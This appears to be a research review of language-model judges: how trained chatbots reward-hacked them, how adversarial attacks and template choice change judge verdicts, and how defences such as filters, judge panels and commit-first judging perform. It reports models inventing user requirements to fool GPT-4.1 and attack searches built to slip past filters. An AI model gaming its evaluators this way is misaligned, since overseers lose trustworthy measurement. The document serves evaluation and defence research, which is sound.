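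Training against the reasoning judges led the chatbot to a trick that also worked on the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, so the reasoning judges did not resist for longer in any useful sense. They may have learned gpt-oss-120b's weakness along with its reasoning. When the judges had learned to reason without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the chatbot's score from gpt-oss-120b fell, as it usually does. But learning from gpt-oss-120b can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

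Liu and colleagues tested the chatbot on Arena-Hard 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also tested a second version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge. The table gives win rates against the benchmark's baseline models, with style control.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
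| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The second version learned a different way to cheat, which was to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the competing answer for ignoring them. Without style control, this version won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts. An ordinary training method produced this cheating, whereas researchers had deliberately designed the null model's answer to cheat a benchmark. The method did not produce it every time, since the two chatbots built from Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

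### Checking the training judge with other judges

Researchers often detect reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hacking, uses the gap between the two scores to measure it. By this measure, Liu and colleagues' chatbot appeared to hack less as it got better at cheating, because both judges gave it high scores.

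In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, the training judge checked the answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular symptom. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted how many all three rejected.

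| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right subject. The medical results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, support the panel's verdict. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

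Even training against the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they were given the list of criteria, but preferred the original when they were not. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

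## How the template changes an attack's success, and what defences cost

Most studies that reword a judge's template do not alter the answers being judged, and most studies of attacks use one template per judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) combines the two approaches in RobustJudge, a test suite that runs attacks under several templates and measures how well defences work. The 2025 version covers 15 attacks, 7 defences and 12 judges on eight tasks, with only 20 to 30 items per task. A later revision has 13 judges, 8 defences and 56 to 600 items per task.

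### What counts as a successful attack

Because an attack can change an answer's quality as well as its score, RobustJudge corrects the score for any change in quality. In outline:

corrected rise = change in the judge's score − change in the answer's quality

An attack succeeds if the corrected rise is above zero. Suppose score and quality both use a ten-point scale, and an attack raises the score from 5 to 7. The attack succeeded if the answer improved by only one point, but failed if it improved by two. An attack also succeeds if it makes the answer one point worse and the score stays at 5, because the judge should have lowered the score.

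The correction is sensible, but the bar for success is very low. If a judge's scores vary at random, about as many will rise as fall under an attack that does nothing, so the attack can "succeed" on up to half of the items. Errors in the quality measure have the same effect. The pointwise rates are therefore more useful for comparing attacks on one judge than for predicting how often a cheat would gain a worthwhile number of points.

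### The same attack under different templates

One attack succeeded against Mistral 7B 37.5% of the time with a plain template and 96.25% of the time with the template from Arena-Hard. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 73.3% between two other templates. Even with only 20 items, chance could not plausibly explain differences this large. A test that used only one template could have rated the same model as safe or as almost defenceless, depending on the template.

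Mistral's result is surprising because Arena-Hard's template has the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two. But the judge has already read both answers when it starts writing, and a 7-billion-parameter model may not write a good answer. The templates also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this instruction.

No template was safest for every judge, so the researchers tried to build a better one for each. They divided the template into six components, including the judge's role, the evaluation criteria and the instruction to write an independent answer. Their method varies one component at a time, keeps the version that best resists the attacks, and moves on to the next.

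This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. If each of the six components had three possible versions, there would be 3⁶ = 729 complete templates, but one pass through the components would need only 18 tests. However, the method can miss versions that work well only in combination. For example, asking for written reasons might help only when the criteria are detailed, and a search that tested this with short criteria would discard it.

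The 2025 version contradicts itself about how well this worked on the judge Openchat. In the text, the optimised template beats Arena-Hard's, with an attack success rate of 6.11% against 20.08%, but the table gives Arena-Hard's rate as 2.08%. The text's figure is probably a typing error, since it differs only by an extra zero. If the table is right, the optimised template let through about three times as many attacks as Arena-Hard's did.

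The later revision replaces the Openchat example with one on Qwen2.5-7B, where the optimised template had a rate of 3.61% and Arena-Hard's had 15.42%. Optimisation can therefore help a great deal, but a team needs to check the result on its own judge. The revision also clarifies that the table reports pairwise comparisons, averaged over six language pairs. These results come from pairwise judging of translations, so they may not carry over to pointwise scoring or to other tasks.

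### Specialised judges, reasoning judges and a commercial service

In the revised study, judges trained specially for grading had no consistent advantage over general-purpose models, and neither did the reasoning models GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Training a judge to grade ordinary answers does not necessarily teach it to handle answers written to deceive it. Special training can still protect a judge against a particular weakness, as it did against nearly empty answers for Zhao and colleagues' Master-RMs.

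The researchers also attacked the judge on Alibaba's PAI platform, a commercial service for building and running AI systems, and reported a vulnerability. They used a single example, and the scores didn't move steadily in one direction. The test suggests that the problem extends beyond research software, but one example can't show how often such an attack would work.

### Defences that alter or screen the answer

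Retokenisation is a defence that breaks an answer's words into different tokens before the judge reads them. A string found by automated search often depends on its exact tokens, so breaking them up can disable it. In RobustJudge's tests, retokenisation reduced the average attack success rate to 16.79%, although it failed against two attacks.

With retokenisation, the judge kept only 29.67% of its utility on ordinary answers, probably because retokenisation split those into pieces too. Attack success alone is therefore a poor measure of a defence. If a program gave every answer a 3, no attack could raise a score, but the grades would be worthless.

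A detector, which is a language model that first checks the answer for signs of an attack, does less damage to ordinary grading. With this defence, attacks succeeded 27.33% of the time and the judge kept 66.67% of its utility. In the 2025 version, the detector was about 66% accurate, which is not much better than guessing if half of the answers contain an attack.

The loss of utility matters most where attacks are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 answers contain an attack, and the detector reduces the judge's utility by a third because it wrongly blocks a third of the honest answers. It would block about 33 honest answers to stop one or two attacks. A person could review the blocked answers, but then the judge would save less work.

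Maloyan compares three filters against panels of judges that vote. The perplexity check rejects text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of random words. The instruction filter checks for wording typical of injected commands, and the moderation filter checks for harmful content. The table gives the success rate of an attack improved by automated search.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
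|---|---|
| None, with Gemma 3 4B as the only judge | 73.8% |
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| Instruction filter | 63.7% |
| Perplexity check | 58.4% |
| All filters combined | 42.1% |
| Panel of three judges | 39.4% |
| Panel of five judges | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven judges | 19.3% |

The way the attack works helps to explain why the filters did so poorly. The search starts with 50 versions of a prompt and improves them over 20 rounds by swapping synonyms, paraphrasing and inserting distracting passages. It ranks each version by

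fitness = 0.8 × attack success + 0.2 × similarity to the original prompt

The similarity term favours versions that stay close in meaning to the original, and the changes are meant to keep the text grammatical. A filter that looks for strange text or standard commands therefore has less to detect. The search needs about 1,000 calls to the judge for each attack.

The margins of error are about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the data don't show whether a panel of three judges works better than all the filters combined. The exact rates are also doubtful, because six of the seven rates for defended judges are impossible with 200 attempts. Maloyan adapted the table from an earlier study with Namiot, which has the same problem. The steady fall in attack success as the panel grows from three judges to seven is more credible than any single rate.

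### What a panel of judges adds

The comparison with Gemma 3 4B favours panels because Gemma was the weakest judge. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus alone, so replacing Gemma with Claude would have given almost as much protection as a panel of three, without the extra calls. A panel of seven still did much better than any single judge in the study.

Voting does not automatically produce such an improvement. If an attack fools each of k judges independently with probability p, it fools the majority with probability

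P(majority fooled) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of k. If p is 45%, a panel of three is fooled 42.5% of the time and a panel of seven 39.2%, so the four extra judges help little. If p is above 50%, adding judges makes the panel more likely to be fooled.

A panel of seven independent judges would match Maloyan's 19.3% attack success rate only if the attack fooled each judge about 35% of the time. It fooled each of the five judges that Maloyan tested alone more often than that, so independent voting among judges like these can't explain the panel's result.

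Maloyan argues that a panel can outvote the member an attack was designed for, because the attack works less well on other models. When Maloyan moved attacks from one open model to another, they succeeded in 50.5% to 62.6% of attempts. In preliminary tests, panels of models from one family gained much less protection, because their members tend to make the same mistakes.

This protection would be weaker against an attacker who can see the panel's final verdict, because they could run the search against the whole panel and keep whatever changes the majority vote. With seven judges, 1,000 attempts would take 7,000 model calls, so the attack would need more computation but would still be possible.

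The panel's owner pays the same sevenfold cost on every answer, including honest ones. Maloyan nevertheless gives the panel a very favourable ratio of benefit to cost:

0.55 / (0.02 + 0.08) ≈ 5.5

In the formula, 0.55 is the fall in attack success, 0.02 is the loss of quality on the main task, and 0.08 is the extra delay when all seven judges run at the same time. The formula leaves out the six extra calls that seven judges require. Counting calls instead of delay would replace 0.08 with 6/7, the extra calls as a share of the total, and lower the ratio to about 0.6. A figure closer to that is more appropriate for a team that pays by the call.

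A panel can also send uncertain cases to a person. In Maloyan's procedure, the program records what share of the judges agreed with the verdict and flags the answer for review if the share is too low. A split vote may mean that an attack fooled some of the judges, but honest borderline answers will also split them.

Panels can reduce template sensitivity too, at least if they average probabilities instead of counting votes. Maloyan proves that changing the prompt can't change the panel's probabilities by more than the average size of the changes in its members' probabilities. Suppose a reworded template changes three judges' probabilities of choosing answer A by 0.4, −0.1 and 0. The panel's probability rises by only 0.1, while the average size of the members' changes is about 0.17. The panel is still less stable than its third member, which did not change. The proof does not cover majority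 votes, which Maloyan used in the experiments.

### Having the judge answer first

Another defence has the judge write its own solution to the problem before it sees the submitted answer. That solution then stays fixed, and the submitted answer passes only if it matches. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. An empty answer or a claim to deserve full marks should fail, because neither matches the judge's solution.

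It matters whether the judge commits to its own answer before or after it sees the submitted one. Gozel cites measurements by Zhou in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the submitted answer in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This may explain why the instruction in Arena-Hard's template gives some judges so little protection. The instruction asks for an independent answer, but the template shows the judge the competing answers beforehand.

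Gozel examined 27 standard judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, which are software packages for setting up judges. Three were for subjective tasks, which have no fixed answer to commit to, and none of the other 24 used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the submitted answer in view. All nine contained the same typo, which showed that they came from the same original prompt. Their developers had evidently tried to make the judges more careful, but had copied the version that Zhou found ineffective.

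To test the defence, Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write short computer programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them using a template from the DeepEval framework. In each run, Sonnet wrote 96 programs in twelve rounds of eight. After each round, an evaluator scored the programs, and the best two served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from the judge and half from visible tests. Hidden tests, which did not affect the selection, checked whether each program was correct.

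Gozel counted a program as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The table gives the results of two runs with each method.

| Task | False successes, standard template | False successes, commit-first | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging number ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Correct |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Wrong |

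On the first task, a program had to merge ranges that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged ranges with a gap between them, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. None of the visible tests exposed the mistake. Opus found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring programs was enough to favour an error that the judge shared, even though nobody had hidden an instruction in the program or tried to deceive the judge.

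Commit-first judging removed this problem completely because the judge's own program was correct. On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly written durations, so the search moved towards programs with the same fault. In one of the two runs, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own program, but the evaluator gave them an average score of 0.99. Under the standard template, the search found fully correct programs by the last round of both runs.

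This defence adds little computation when many answers address the same question, because the judge has to solve each question only once. With one answer per question, it roughly doubles the number of calls. The larger drawback is that it works only for questions with an answer that can be matched, and only if the judge gets that answer right. Where a verified reference answer exists, a program can compare the submitted answer with it, which avoids the judge's mistakes.

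### Testing the judge on the task beforehand

Gozel proposes a cheap test of whether commit-first judging is safe. The judge solves each task three times, and the hidden tests check its solutions. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Neither judge ever solved the duration task, which correctly predicted that the defence would fail there. On the range-merging task, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one. Haiku was also much harder to mislead with the standard template, giving 4 false successes in 96, while Opus gave 90 in one run and 93 in another. The smaller, cheaper model was therefore the better judge for this task, although Gozel ran Haiku only once.

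Opus's result on the same task casts doubt on Gozel's claim that the test predicts where the defence is safe. If Opus solves the task only one time in three, its committed solution should usually be wrong, and the chance of two correct solutions in a row is one in nine. Yet the defence worked in both runs. Three attempts are too few to estimate the true rate reliably, so Opus may be better at the task than the test suggested, or the two runs may have been lucky. A team would need more than three attempts before relying on the judge's own answer.

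Gozel's experiment used only four tasks, and on two of them Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so a defence had no false successes to prevent. The results show that commit-first judging can remove false successes or increase them, but they don't show how often each would happen in ordinary use.

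## What agreement with people does and does not show

If the human labels are right, high agreement with them shows that a judge was accurate on the answers tested. It does not establish that the judge is stable, meaning that it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, or that it resists answers written to mislead it.

A judge can be consistent, agree with people or resist manipulation without doing the other two. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts in Norman and colleagues' tests, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. The smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted the fewest master keys, but its kappa with people was 0.10. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with people, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted most of the nearly empty answers it was given. WildGuard was 93% accurate on ordinary replies, but it missed every harmful reply when Eiras and colleagues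 surrounded the harmful content with harmless text.

A judge's accuracy limits how often its verdicts can change between templates. If a judge is right on 95% of items under each of two templates, and each item has only one right verdict, its verdicts can differ on at most 10% of items. Accuracy on an ordinary test sample puts no such limit on errors under attack, because the sample contains no adversarial answers.

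Even a judge's accuracy may not carry over to new answers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* checked WildGuard against new human labels and found an accuracy of 88% and a kappa of 0.517. The researchers had predicted at least 90% and 0.8.

### Thirteen judges on an easy task

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people rarely disagree, so that the judges' errors would stand out. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. Eleven of the judges were language models from 2024 or earlier, and two were simple text-matching programs. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human markers agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

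The researchers measured agreement with Scott's pi, which resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. The best judges, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people. Raw agreement was less informative, because some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the score people gave it.

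Most judges were lenient. To measure this, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge recognises the right verdict with probability P and otherwise says "correct" with probability L. It follows that

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − P) × L

share of correct answers rejected = (1 − P) × (1 − L)

The last two columns apply these formulas to the published estimates.

| Judge | P | L | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
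|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer.

Thakur and colleagues also tried four templates, from 45 to 301 tokens long. The two shortest only asked for a verdict, and the longer ones added guidelines and then examples. The three strongest judges changed little and improved slightly with more detail, while the others agreed less with people as the instructions got longer. The templates differ in content as well as length, so the test doesn't isolate complexity. Still, the results suggest that a detailed template written for a strong judge may not suit a weaker one.

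### How a poor marker can produce a good ranking

Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, and the program that searched for the reference answer inside the reply had 0.64. Yet both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, whichever model wrote them. The reported score is then 30% plus half the true score.

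| Model | True score | Expected reported score | Verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 26% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 22% |
| D | 82% | 71% | 22% |

With 1,000 questions per model, independent errors give each reported score a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. The judge will almost certainly rank A, B and C correctly, although more than a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. But it will put D below C about 30% of the time, because the expected gap between them has shrunk to one point.

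Adding more weak models to the list would raise the overall correlation without helping the judge separate C from D. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns of this with judges that assess search systems, where developers mostly want to compare the best few. The example also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error for every model. If the judge favours one model's style, even a large sample won't correct the ranking.

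Real rankings can go badly wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges compare nine systems in 4,000 pairings and checked the resulting rankings against human votes. It used Kendall's tau:

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs of systems in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Nine systems form 36 pairs. Two judges had a tau of 0.889, which means each ordered two pairs differently from the voters. Two others each ordered six pairs differently, for a tau of 0.667, and the fifth ordered fifteen differently, for a tau of 0.167. The cheaper judges, a Claude Haiku and a Gemini Flash-Lite model, agreed with the voters more than the two larger Claude models did.

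A judge's scores can also correlate well with human scores even if the judge is consistently too harsh or too generous. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those also had a kappa in the range that the study counts as human-level.

### Tests with a better answer in each pair

Human preferences are a weak standard when people disagree about which answer is better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. Experts agreed on 94% of the labels, compared with 66% and 63% for two earlier collections.

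In 319 of the pairs, the wrong answer looks attractive. For the largest group of these, the researchers took an instruction similar to the user's and used a good answer to it as the wrong answer. The right answer was a weaker model's response to the user's actual instruction. The researchers kept mainly pairs that misled judges based on ChatGPT, then checked every pair by hand. ChatGPT therefore scored worse than chance on these pairs partly because of how they were selected.

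GPT-4's accuracy on the attractive wrong answers was 73.1% with a plain template and 80.8% after the researchers added a few general rules, such as putting the instruction first. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark, weighted by the number of pairs in each group, was about 76% with the plain template and 87% with the best one. GLM-5.1 had the top score in a July 2026 audit, at 90.0%. The best template therefore raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 11 points, nearly as much as the roughly 14 points gained from three years of newer models.

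*JudgeBench* tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one on hard questions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style offers few clues to which is correct.

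With a plain template, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. A judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, so random guessing between A and B would score only 25%, and the paper is too harsh in calling GPT-4o's result no better than guessing. The best judge in the study, o3-mini, scored 80.9%.

Judges were usually about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the same questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% as a solver. On coding, however, it solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. Judges also struggled with their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell to 44.8% when it had written the pairs itself, rather than GPT-4o.

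Newer judges get nearly all of JudgeBench right. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. They scored one verdict per pair, which is an easier test than requiring the correct verdict in both orders. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in their test, compared with 56.6% in the original study using that study's better template.

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

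Norman and colleagues' 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them. With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties. Studies should still report kappa, calculated on the same items as the percentage.

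MT-Bench also failed to show progress that was obvious on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.465 | 0.283 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose it for its agreement with human preferences would have had a poor judge of correctness.

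In the July audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked whether upgrading a judge reliably improves it. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets, with two other models for comparison. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a clear gain, on LLMBar and on votes from Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, a collection of general comparisons, the 32B model scored 76.9%, slightly below the 1.7B model's 77.9%. No judge led on all four datasets.

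The more accurate judges reversed fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places. This is partly arithmetic, since a judge that is right 90% of the time in each order can reverse at most 20% of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7, the latest release, still reversed 14.7%.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel corrects its members' mistakes only if the members make different ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority label.

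For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors correlated. With k judges and an average correlation r, a standard formula from survey research gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 independent votes.

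The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them, as each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456.

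Ambiguity is not the main cause of these errors. Some may be defensible, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, and to 1.99 on a separate test with fixed correct answers.

Other kinds of judge may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language-model judges also made nearly all the confident errors of the decision model Jev.

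### What a majority vote is worth

Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had erred independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A system that sends only split votes to a person, as Maloyan proposes, would miss these errors. Split votes are still a useful warning, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of them.

Close agreement between judges is weak evidence for the same reason. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal work, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may be true, but judges with the same biases would also agree, and only human marks or known answers can distinguish the two explanations.

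Panels are still useful when a team lacks the labelled data to find out which judge is best, because a panel is safer than picking one judge at random. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, and their vote was 4.5 points better. The psychosis study found a similar pattern. Its three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the human consensus, and their majority vote had 0.74.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In the July audit, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

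A panel also gives less protection against attacks when its judges share weaknesses. A trick that works on several models, like the invented rule that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, can win a majority of the panel's votes.

### Where judges hold up well

Low cost is the clearest advantage of language-model judges. In April 2026, list prices for the judges in Norman and colleagues' study ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. If a comparison takes 1,500 input tokens, the input for 10,000 comparisons costs $75 with Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive judge, and $9 with Kimi K2.5. The output adds a small amount. Kimi K2.5 had a kappa of 0.720 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.875 for Opus.

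Judges are also consistent. Norman and colleagues measured an average repeat reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench, whereas the benchmark's human labellers agreed with each other on 63% of comparisons when ties counted. The first figure measures a judge's agreement with itself, and the second measures agreement between different people. Still, one judge can apply the same template to every answer, while a large human study has to divide the work among people with different standards.

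A judge can't reasonably be expected to reach near-perfect agreement with people on tasks where people disagree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests machine-written research surveys, the average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between two experts. On one of the July audit's datasets, which contains answers to technical questions, the best judge's kappa was 0.620, and the kappa between people was 0.562. On PandaLM, where people agreed much more closely, the best judge reached only 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people.

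Matching people in this way shows that a judge is about as good a stand-in as another person on ordinary answers, but not that it would be as hard to fool.

### What a study should report

As a minimum check before using a judge, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each prompt at least three times, and testing on at least two different kinds of benchmark. Their list leaves out rewording and attacks, which a fuller report would include.

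| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and test dates | Another version can give different scores, and providers sometimes change hosted models silently |
| Full template and the rule for reading verdicts | Wording, layout and unreadable replies can all change the result |
| Kappa, both error rates and human agreement on the same items | A single percentage hides chance agreement and leniency |
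| Repeat runs and both answer orders | These separate noise from position bias |
| Several wordings of the template | One wording can't reveal template sensitivity |
| Results on answers written to mislead the judge | Ordinary answers don't test resistance |
| Correlation between errors, for a panel | The number of judges overstates the number of independent votes |

Running the same prompt repeatedly can't replace testing several wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness of the model's output. JudgeSense therefore measures both this randomness and the effect of wording.

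The rule a program uses to read judges' verdicts can affect their measured accuracy. In the July audit's experiment with debating judges, the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't save the original replies. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points after the debates, but Yang, Hou and Yang couldn't tell how much of the gain came from debating and how much from correcting those default verdicts.

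*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is in many ways a good example of how to check a judge against human labels. It set two requirements in advance: a kappa of at least 0.70, and human labellers rejecting no more than 15% of the judge's accusations of lying. Each candidate judge had to meet both on 30 items used to develop the template and on 30 more that people labelled only after the template was final. Each judge graded every item three times. GPT-5.1 passed with a combined kappa of 0.815 and one inconsistent label. However, the sample is small, and these checks included no reworded templates or attacks.

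An attack test should report results for each attack separately and include honest answers. It should also adapt at least one attack to the judge, because passing a fixed list of attacks shows only that the judge resists those attacks.

The computing cost is rarely a good reason to skip the stability checks. Testing 300 pairs with three wordings, two answer orders and three repeats takes 5,400 calls. At 1,500 tokens each, the calls cost about $40 with the most expensive of Norman and colleagues' judges. The human labels will usually cost far more, and they can be reused for every wording, order and repeat.
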